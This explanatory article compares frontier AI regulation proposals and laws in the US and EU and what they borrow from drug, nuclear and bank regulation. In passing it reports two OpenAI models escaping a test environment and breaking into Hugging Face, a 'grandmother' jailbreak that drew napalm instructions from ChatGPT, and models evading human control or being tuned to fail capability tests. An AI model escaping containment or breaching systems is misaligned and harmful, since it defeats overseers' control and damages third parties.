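# Frontier AI regulation that combines licensing with continuing supervision: the main proposals and what they borrow from drug, nuclear and bank regulation

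## Licences, supervision and the regimes that AI proposals copy

Frontier AI regulation is the law, most of it still only proposed, on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Since 2023 legislators, academics, think tanks and AI companies have proposed schemes under which a developer would need permission before training or releasing such a model, and would stay under official oversight afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, openly favoured licences in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Very little of what these schemes propose has become law. Most of them borrow from older regimes, above all those for medicines, nuclear reactors and banks.

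### Frontier models and why release is hard to undo

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Statutes need a more precise definition, and most use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law applies. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares this measure to counting how often the beads of an abacus move. The American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU sets it at 10^25, and the European Commission may also designate models below its threshold case by case if their capabilities warrant it.

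The number is appealing because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the then-latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As training methods become more efficient, more capable models will also fall below the threshold. To account for this, California's statute requires yearly advice, from 2027, on whether to change it.

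Regulators worry about the moment of release because much of what follows is permanent. A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can switch off a model kept on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve malware or weapon designs that users have already obtained, or parameters that a thief has already copied. Models can also cause harm before release. Companies first use their models in-house, a practice known as internal deployment, and in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

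### Gates and supervision

An approval gate is a point that a developer may not lawfully pass without an authority's permission. It may come before training, before release, or both. Continuing supervision is everything the authority can do after giving permission: inspect, demand reports, order corrections, and withdraw the permission. A hybrid proposal combines supervision with a gate or with a power to block a release.

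Driving licences show why most regimes combine licensing with continuing supervision. The driving test keeps people who cannot steer or brake off the road, whereas penalties alone would come only after someone had been hurt. But the test lasts perhaps forty minutes, and the candidate is sober and trying hard, so it cannot show how the same person will drive at night, when late for work or at the age of eighty. The state therefore continues to monitor drivers with speed cameras and penalty points, and can eventually disqualify them.

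AI developers resemble the driver in that tests before release sample a model's behaviour under conditions the testers thought of, and users then find others.

### The regimes that the proposals copy

In the United States, a drug company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin trials in people. To sell the drug, it then needs FDA approval, based on trial evidence of safety and effectiveness. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA inspects its factories and can require further studies. As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw approval, which makes it illegal to sell the drug.

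Nuclear licensing starts earlier, before the reactor is built. A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and to run it, either in two steps or in one combined licence. Once the plant is operating, resident inspectors work on site, the operator reports abnormal events, and significant changes to the plant need a licence amendment. The commission can order a shutdown or revoke the licence.

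Banking works differently. A charter lets a company operate as a bank, and regulators don't approve each loan. Most of the regulation happens after the charter is granted. Examiners visit regularly, and at the largest banks they are present almost continuously. They read internal files, give the bank a confidential rating and tell it what to fix. Regulators can remove a bank's managers or order it to stop a practice. As a last resort, they close the bank and put a receiver in charge.

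Aviation regulators certify an aircraft's design before it enters service. If a fault is found later, they order repairs to all aircraft of that design or ground them. Most American securities brokers must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules, examines its members and can expel them. A government commission oversees FINRA.

These regimes license different things. The FDA approves a product, the nuclear regulator licenses a facility and its operator, and the bank regulator licenses a firm. An AI proposal has to choose among these too. A regime that licenses models must decide what counts as a new model, while one that licenses companies can avoid that question but has to examine how each company works internally.

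### American law in late 2026

As of December 2026, California's frontier AI rules are in force, while New York and Illinois have enacted rules that have not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315 and became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

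The three statutes share most of their wording. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. A system card, the document of tests and limits that companies already publish with a model, meets this requirement. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state and, normally every three months, send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The main differences between the statutes appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of that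 law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
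| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Filing needed to operate | No | Every two years | Yearly |
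| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million, for repeat violations | $3 million, for repeat violations |

None of the three requires prior approval. The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so the state may learn of a model on the same day as the public.

The filings in New York and Illinois resemble a licence but are a form of registration. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and need not describe what the model can do. Neither act sets out a safety ground for rejecting a statement. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, for companies that by definition take in more than $500 million. New York borrowed from banking regulation by putting the new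 office inside the department that supervises its banks and insurers and making developers pay the running costs, but it gave the office no examiners with a right to enter developers' premises.

According to CSIS, the New York and California bills both included a requirement for third-party checks at some stage, but the final texts did not, in New York after fierce opposition. The requirement survived in Illinois. The auditor there cannot have a financial stake in the developer, sees unredacted material, and reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the act, including its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe to release. California's SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in its successors.

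Supporters see the modesty as a virtue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

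ARI's claim seems right for the three states. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a weak framework, honestly described and faithfully followed, appears to satisfy the law. That would give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise promising less. The statutes limit this slightly by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. As a claim about all law, though, ARI's is too broad because it leaves out Europe.

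### What the EU AI Office can do

According to European Commission guidance, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the dangers they must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. These duties began in August 2025. For the first year, however, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

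It has been able to since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the powers in rising order. The office may demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and in serious cases ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Evaluation is a second step, open to the office when documents prove insufficient or when its scientific panel raises an alert, and access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

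Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. A provider must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The EU can supervise models continuously and withdraw them from the market, which gives it more power than any American state has over AI but less than the FDA has over drugs.

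It is hard to say after four months how well this will work. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The lack of information is more worrying than the lack of staff, because the power to recall a model is of little use if nobody tells the office what the model did. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The Institute for Law & AI says that OpenAI did not report another incident, in May 2026, possibly in part because the scope of the reporting duty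 is unclear (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

### CAISI, the American testing body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but the federal government has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed under President Trump. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 it had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models' capabilities and implications for national security before public release. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

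CAISI gets early access to models, but its agreements give it no power to hold back their release. When the government cut off foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models that same month, it used an export control directive. Many of the proposals to require federal approval before release still build on CAISI, because it already has testers and a working relationship with the companies.

### Six questions for every proposal

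Proposals with similar names can differ in almost everything that matters, and the labels "licensing" and "oversight" do little to sort them. These questions do more:

1. Who is covered? A compute threshold, a revenue floor and a list of dangerous capabilities each catch different companies, and some proposals reach data centres as well.
2. What must the developer show? The answer can be as slight as a contact address or as heavy as evidence that a model will stay under control.
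3. Who decides? It may be an agency, a private assessor under government licence, or the developer itself with someone checking afterwards.
4. What follows release? Some schemes send inspectors, and others wait for the company to report.
5. How are changes handled? Developers alter models after release, and a substantial modification is a change large enough to require a new assessment. Under the state laws the developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is that large.
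6. How is permission withdrawn? Someone needs the authority to do it, on stated grounds and quickly enough to matter, and for an open-weight model the order would reach the developer but not the copies.

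## The US Senate's licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license his industry on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Over the next two and a half years, senators turned the idea into a one-page framework and two bills, none of which became law. The bills moved away from licensing. The 2024 bill would have let an official veto a release, and the 2025 bill would have required developers to put their models through tests that had no pass mark.

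### The hearing of May 2023

Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI companies, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Senator John Kennedy asked all three which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) includes their answers.

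Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass tests set by the agency for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit the results. Later in the hearing, he said models should also meet safety standards before training.

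Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release, and a "nimble monitoring agency" that could recall a product afterwards. The developer would have to make a safety case, arguing to qualified outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. He also asked for money for safety research. Under his proposal, a company might release a model to a million or ten million people and observe the results, but it would need outside review before reaching a hundred million. Basing the requirement on the number of users would work for misinformation and bad medical advice, which took up much of his testimony and do more damage the more people use the model, but it works poorly for weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

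Both men described what would now count as a hybrid proposal, and several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. He thought the threat of losing a licence would make companies careful, and Altman agreed. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

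Montgomery disagreed, saying IBM wanted "precision regulation", with strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and none for the technology itself. She told Graham that no new agency was needed, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that regulating by use is difficult because the same chatbot can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. A general-purpose model has no particular use when it is released, so a regulator who waits for one will be too late to block the release.

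The witnesses said less about which models should need a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer to list capabilities, and named two: manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He told Hirono that the licence was for much more powerful future systems, and "not for what these models are capable of today", which implies that OpenAI's own products would not yet have needed one.

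### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley disagreed with him about that. They announced a "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. The framework used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a model that the new regime should cover.

The text, which Senator Richard Blumenthal published on his website, fits on one page, with one paragraph on licensing. An "independent oversight body" would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These groups are very different, since only a handful of companies could build a GPT-4 in 2023, while a facial recognition vendor might be quite small.

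To hold a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, which normally means controls on what data a company collects and trains on
- reporting of adverse incidents

The framework names these programmes without describing them. All four are requirements on the company, and the framework sets no result that a model must achieve. A developer needs a testing programme, for example, but the framework does not say that a model which tests badly must stay off the market. In this respect it is closer to a bank charter than to the drug approval Marcus had asked for.

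The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that excludes companies that already have a licence, although the duty to "maintain" the programmes makes little sense unless someone checks on them later. The page also adds some oversight after release. The body would run a public database of models and serious incidents, state attorneys general might share in enforcement, and people harmed by AI could sue. Hawley had preferred lawsuits at the hearing, where he asked why Congress did not simply open the courts.

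The framework has no threshold for "sophisticated" and no standard of proof, so an applicant could not tell how good its testing must be. It does not specify how long a licence lasts or how a company renews it. It also omits revocation, which is odd because Altman and Graham had both insisted on it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal framework does not make clear whether a company would need a licence to develop a model or only to deploy it. It would require developers to "register" and then refers to "licensing requirements". In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took this to mean that a company would need a licence to develop a model. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues took it to mean that a company would register a model's development and need a licence to deploy it. The answer determines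 whether a company would have to wait for a licence before an expensive training run or after the model is finished.

Even friendly readers wanted more detail. The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria, thresholds that adjust as training becomes more efficient, and a fast-track exemption for systems such as fraud detection. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a licensing body would first need definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. A one-page statement of principles can fairly leave these details for later, and Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. AGORA's archive entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), lists the framework as proposed, not enacted.

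Another Senate bill would license companies, which avoids having to decide which models need a licence. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, as Guha and colleagues describe it, would require "dominant" platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence to operate. Dominance depends on monthly users and yearly sales. Top executives would certify every year that the company complies with many duties on disclosure, privacy and competition. Licensing companies this way would be simpler to administer, but it would not cover a dangerous model from a company with few customers.

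### The 2024 bill: a power to veto releases

A different group of senators wrote the first of the two bills on frontier models. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill settles many questions that the framework left open.

The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its head would need Senate confirmation and national security experience. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. The bill authorises $50 million.

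A model would be covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, people in the United States could use it, and it was either general-purpose or built for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cyber operations. The office could consider only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This would leave out much of what worried the senators in 2023, such as election misinformation and lost jobs, as well as the risk that a model escapes human control.

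The bill would also require anyone who owns a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location. Such a centre would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days at its full theoretical speed. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers, find out who ultimately owns them, and report any that looked like a security risk.

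The review would work as follows:

1. Within a year of enactment, the office designs a test. It measures how much a model adds to a baseline, defined as what a person could do towards such a weapon or attack without access to a covered model.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The head of the office may open a review. The office then scores the results against a standard rubric and can demand more material. It has 90 days from the date on which it accepts the notice.
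4. If the risks to national security are "insufficiently mitigated", the head may prohibit deployment. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review, with an explanation.
5. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a limit of 90 days.

Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison. Other violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

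As in drug regulation, the developer tests the product and the office judges it. But a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, while under S.5616 a model is lawful unless the office prohibits it. This is closer to American merger control, where companies notify the government of a deal and it can then object. Merging companies must wait after they notify, however, and S.5616 doesn't expressly require a developer to wait while the office reviews its model. The Secretary could set timelines by regulation. Without them, a developer could release a model on the same day it notified the office, and if the model were open-weight, a later prohibition would achieve very little.

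Supervision after release is weaker still. Developers would have to follow standards for adversarial testing during training and for protecting model parameters from theft, and report on how they do so. But the only review that can lead to a prohibition starts when someone is "seeking to deploy" a model, and the bill grants no express power to recall one already in use. It counts a company that fine-tunes a covered model as a developer but does not specify how much fine-tuning requires a new test. It also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer, so a company could use an untested model internally indefinitely.

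The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended, fifteen days after Romney introduced it, and Romney retired at the same time.

### The 2025 bill: compulsory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but puts the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up a programme to test advanced models, partly in classified conditions. The tests would include "red teams" who attack a model as skilled criminals or spies would.

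Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas S.5616 set that sum as the maximum. The bill also goes further than S.5616 because the duty to take part begins when a company takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask about unreleased models. It lacks the earlier bill's procedures for protecting developers' secrets, which is a serious omission because the programme could collect the parameters of every leading American model.

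After the tests, the developer gets a report on the risks found. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that has cooperated fully may deploy a model even if the report is terrible. The bill also does not explicitly require testing to finish before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market. That description is accurate but incomplete, because developers only have to take part in the testing to be allowed to release a model.

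The bill covers far more kinds of harm than S.5616, including the erosion of civil liberties and damage to labour markets. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one. Such loose drafting is tolerable because the bill sets no pass mark and uses the definition to collect data. If the same definition were a ground for refusing a licence, it would let the government block any system.

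The senators wanted to learn more before regulating. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including "licensing requirements". It would update the plan every year until the programme expired after seven years. It would also prepare options for handling artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might evade their control. The bill names nationalisation as one option.

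The trade blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department no real regulatory authority and no new money. It still called the scheme de facto regulation, because the bill penalizes withholding information, and expected it to become active regulation. That prediction seems fair, because a department that held every leading model's parameters and test results would be the obvious place to put a licensing power later. CAISI, whose testing agreements are voluntary, has nothing comparable.

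The Senate sent this bill to the Commerce Committee too, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and attention has moved to the bills of 2026.

### Who gains from a licence

The most common objection to these proposals is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, and they can also help write the rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, warned that licensing might concentrate market power in "a handful of well-resourced companies" and hinder useful safety research by people with less money. Many people were suspicious because the head of OpenAI was himself asking for licences.

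At the hearing, Altman answered that the pressure should fall "on us" and on Google, and that a threshold should spare start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects. This is a fairly good answer for the two bills, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay for a compliance department. It does not work for the framework, which has no threshold and whose second category covers makers of facial recognition.

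A fixed threshold also exempts fewer companies over time, because more developers will cross 10^26 as computing gets cheaper. S.5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years. The 2025 bill lets the Energy Department propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, and Congress has been slow to act on AI.

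The threshold does not solve the separate problem of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Hawley told the witnesses that this usually happened to agencies, and gave it as a reason to prefer lawsuits. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, but he too listed capture among the dangers, along with rules that looked strict, changed nothing and kept small companies out.

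If anything, a high threshold makes capture more likely. When an agency regulates only five or six companies, its staff must learn the technology from those companies and will probably look to them for their next jobs. Blumenthal worried about expertise as well as money. He told the witnesses that if an agency didn't have enough scientists of its own, "you guys will run circles around 'em". The framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture. Neither bill contains any, although S.5616 would have let the office set pay for 50 specialists, which would have helped it compete for them.

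### Whether a regulator could do the job

Guha and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford, asked in the George Washington Law Review whether anyone could carry out these proposals. They checked each of the four most common ideas (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) to see whether the necessary methods exist (technical feasibility) and whether an agency could run it (institutional feasibility). They found serious problems with all four.

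They argue that disclosure works when people can understand the information, act on it and check it, and that it tends to fail because people can't check it. A 2020 presidential order told federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and the border agency at first left its facial recognition off its list.

Registration has a similar weakness, although it looks simpler. Sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for lateness. Yet almost 55 per cent of the trials in one sample broke the rules, and officials had been reluctant to punish anyone. This is a bad sign for the filings that New York and Illinois will soon require of AI developers.

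Under licensing, an agency must review an application and decide whether to allow the activity before it begins. Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write standards for a general-purpose model that hold for every use. The Stanford brief adds that a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and test standards would take "months, if not years" to establish. Guha and colleagues consider auditing effective but expensive. Like licensing, it needs agreed criteria, and the auditors must be independent of the companies they check.

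Some of their objections are about evasion. When the US government restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just under the limit. A developer could likewise adjust a model so that it failed a capability test but kept the capability. This is a weakness in S.5616, where the developer runs the test. Models also gain abilities after release, when someone fine-tunes them or connects them to other software, so an exemption that was justified at release may no longer be justified months later.

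These arguments apply most strongly to the framework, which was meant to cover every kind of harm with one licence. S.5616 avoids several of them because regulators would measure only five related risks and examine few models, whereas a broad register might have to include a large share of the 120,000 models that the article counted on the Hugging Face platform. The hardest part, deciding how much protection is "sufficient", would still depend on a rubric that officials would have a year to write. The 2025 bill does not require that judgement.

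Guha and colleagues also doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons. In an appendix, they compared ChatGPT's answers with Wikipedia and found much the same information in both. That comparison is now old, and after the Hugging Face break-in it became hard to argue the same about cyberattacks. Their demand that regulators measure how much a model adds to existing danger is still sensible.

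S.5616, which Romney introduced the week the article appeared, has a version of that measure in its baseline. But the baseline excludes only help from covered models, so it includes whatever a person can do with models below the threshold, many of them free to download. As these models improve each year, the baseline rises and each new frontier model appears to add less. This is defensible, since blocking a model does little good when a free one gives the same help. But the office could find less and less reason to block anything while the total danger grew.

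## The 2023 academic blueprint for frontier AI regulation

Two months after Altman's testimony, 24 researchers and lawyers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a much fuller case for regulating the most capable models. The paper argued that governments should oversee these models from training onwards and might eventually have to license them. Eight of the 24 listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of the AI company Cohere as an affiliation, and most of the others worked at universities and think tanks.

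"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "could" pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such risks include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed duties would begin before anyone knew what a model was able to do.

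### Three problems

Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, which *Frontier AI Regulation* calls the unexpected capabilities problem. Average performance improves smoothly with more computation, but individual skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Sceptics reply that the jumps come from marking answers as either right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. *Frontier AI Regulation* counters that right or wrong is often what matters, for example in whether a self-driving car crashes.

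People also discover models' abilities after release. Anderljung and Korinek, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 in a 2024 article with the same main title, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Researchers had been using GPT-3 widely for nine months before anyone noticed how much better it reasoned when told to think step by step.

The deployment safety problem is that safeguards fail. In April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers also can't see the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a propagandist and a marketing department may ask for the same text.

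The final problem is proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs much less, so far more people can misuse a model than could build one. Models spread through open release, imitation and theft. When Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms.

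These problems make each other worse. If a dangerous ability is discovered only after release, criminals may already have the model. The paper concluded that regulators had to act during development, at release and afterwards.

### From self-regulation to licences

The 2023 blueprint has three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection would let regulators see how frontier AI is being developed. The government would ensure that developers complied with the standards.

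For compliance, the authors described three levels of increasing force:

1. Companies regulate themselves, perhaps with voluntary certificates. The authors thought this useful for building up expertise but probably insufficient.
2. A supervisory authority enforces the standards. It can demand information, inspect sites, name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. Much of this comes from financial regulation.
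3. Developers need a licence. The authority no longer has to wait for a violation, because nobody may proceed without its permission.

Since then, American state laws have reached the lower part of the second level by requiring reports and imposing fines. The EU's AI Office is near the top of that level because it can order a model off the market.

The paper distinguishes between two kinds of licence. A licence to deploy, which it compares to drug approval, would let a developer release a new model widely. The developer would have to show that it met the safety standards both to get the licence and to keep it, so the licence combines an approval gate with continuing supervision.

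A development licence would come before a deployment licence, which the paper argued might not be enough on its own. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on paid workers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on sale. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect its models from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each training run. There would be no model to test yet, so the licence would depend mostly on how the company is run.

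The paper cites two precedents for such early permission, the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the US programme that controls who may hold dangerous pathogens. Laboratories in that programme must register, vet their staff and accept inspections. The inspections would carry over well to AI companies, but the programme's list of pathogens would not. Officials can list anthrax because they know what it does, but nobody can be sure what a model will do before it is trained.

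*Frontier AI Regulation* did not propose introducing either licence immediately. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could create "excessive regulatory burdens" out of proportion to the risk, and that licences would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. It also raised the concern that hasty rules would lock in poor tests and burden safety research. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, by contrast, would have licensed existing models, and used GPT-4 as its example.

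The paper did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and it expressly took no position on which agency should be in charge. Anderljung and Korinek later suggested a new federal body, possibly in the Commerce Department. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince the regulator that the danger from the riskiest systems was acceptable.

### The first safety standards

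The authors proposed four minimum standards. Developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts should examine the model as well. The results should determine whether and how the developer releases it, and the developer should keep monitoring it afterwards. For the release decision, they sketched four grades of risk:

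| Result of the assessment | Their example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra limits |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limit who gets the parameters and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release with safeguards such as identity checks and banned uses |
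| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release, guard against theft and consider deletion |

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. It would collect incident reports and tighten the safeguards if the model moved to a higher grade. It would also have to be legally and technically able to withdraw the model at short notice. The blueprint acknowledges that "large" needs a better definition, so it leaves open when a changed model requires a new assessment.

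The paper also suggested other practices for developers of frontier models, such as maintaining strong security, forecasting a model's abilities before training it, and avoiding the use of far more computation than went into the largest model known to be safe.

### How a compute threshold loses its grip

To identify before training which models the rules would cover, the paper suggests a compute threshold of 10^26 operations as one option. A training run of that size cost roughly $100 million in computing alone in 2023. The paper acknowledges that a fixed threshold has a weakness, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires.

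Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then reproduce it with roughly a ninth of the computation at which the law starts to apply.

The threefold rate comes from an older Epoch AI paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Newer estimates are higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these rates, based on the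 least computation that any model has needed to match an existing level of capability.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years for a capability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^22 |

These rates are estimated from few data points, and much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of the gain may also appear only in very large training runs, in which case small developers would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

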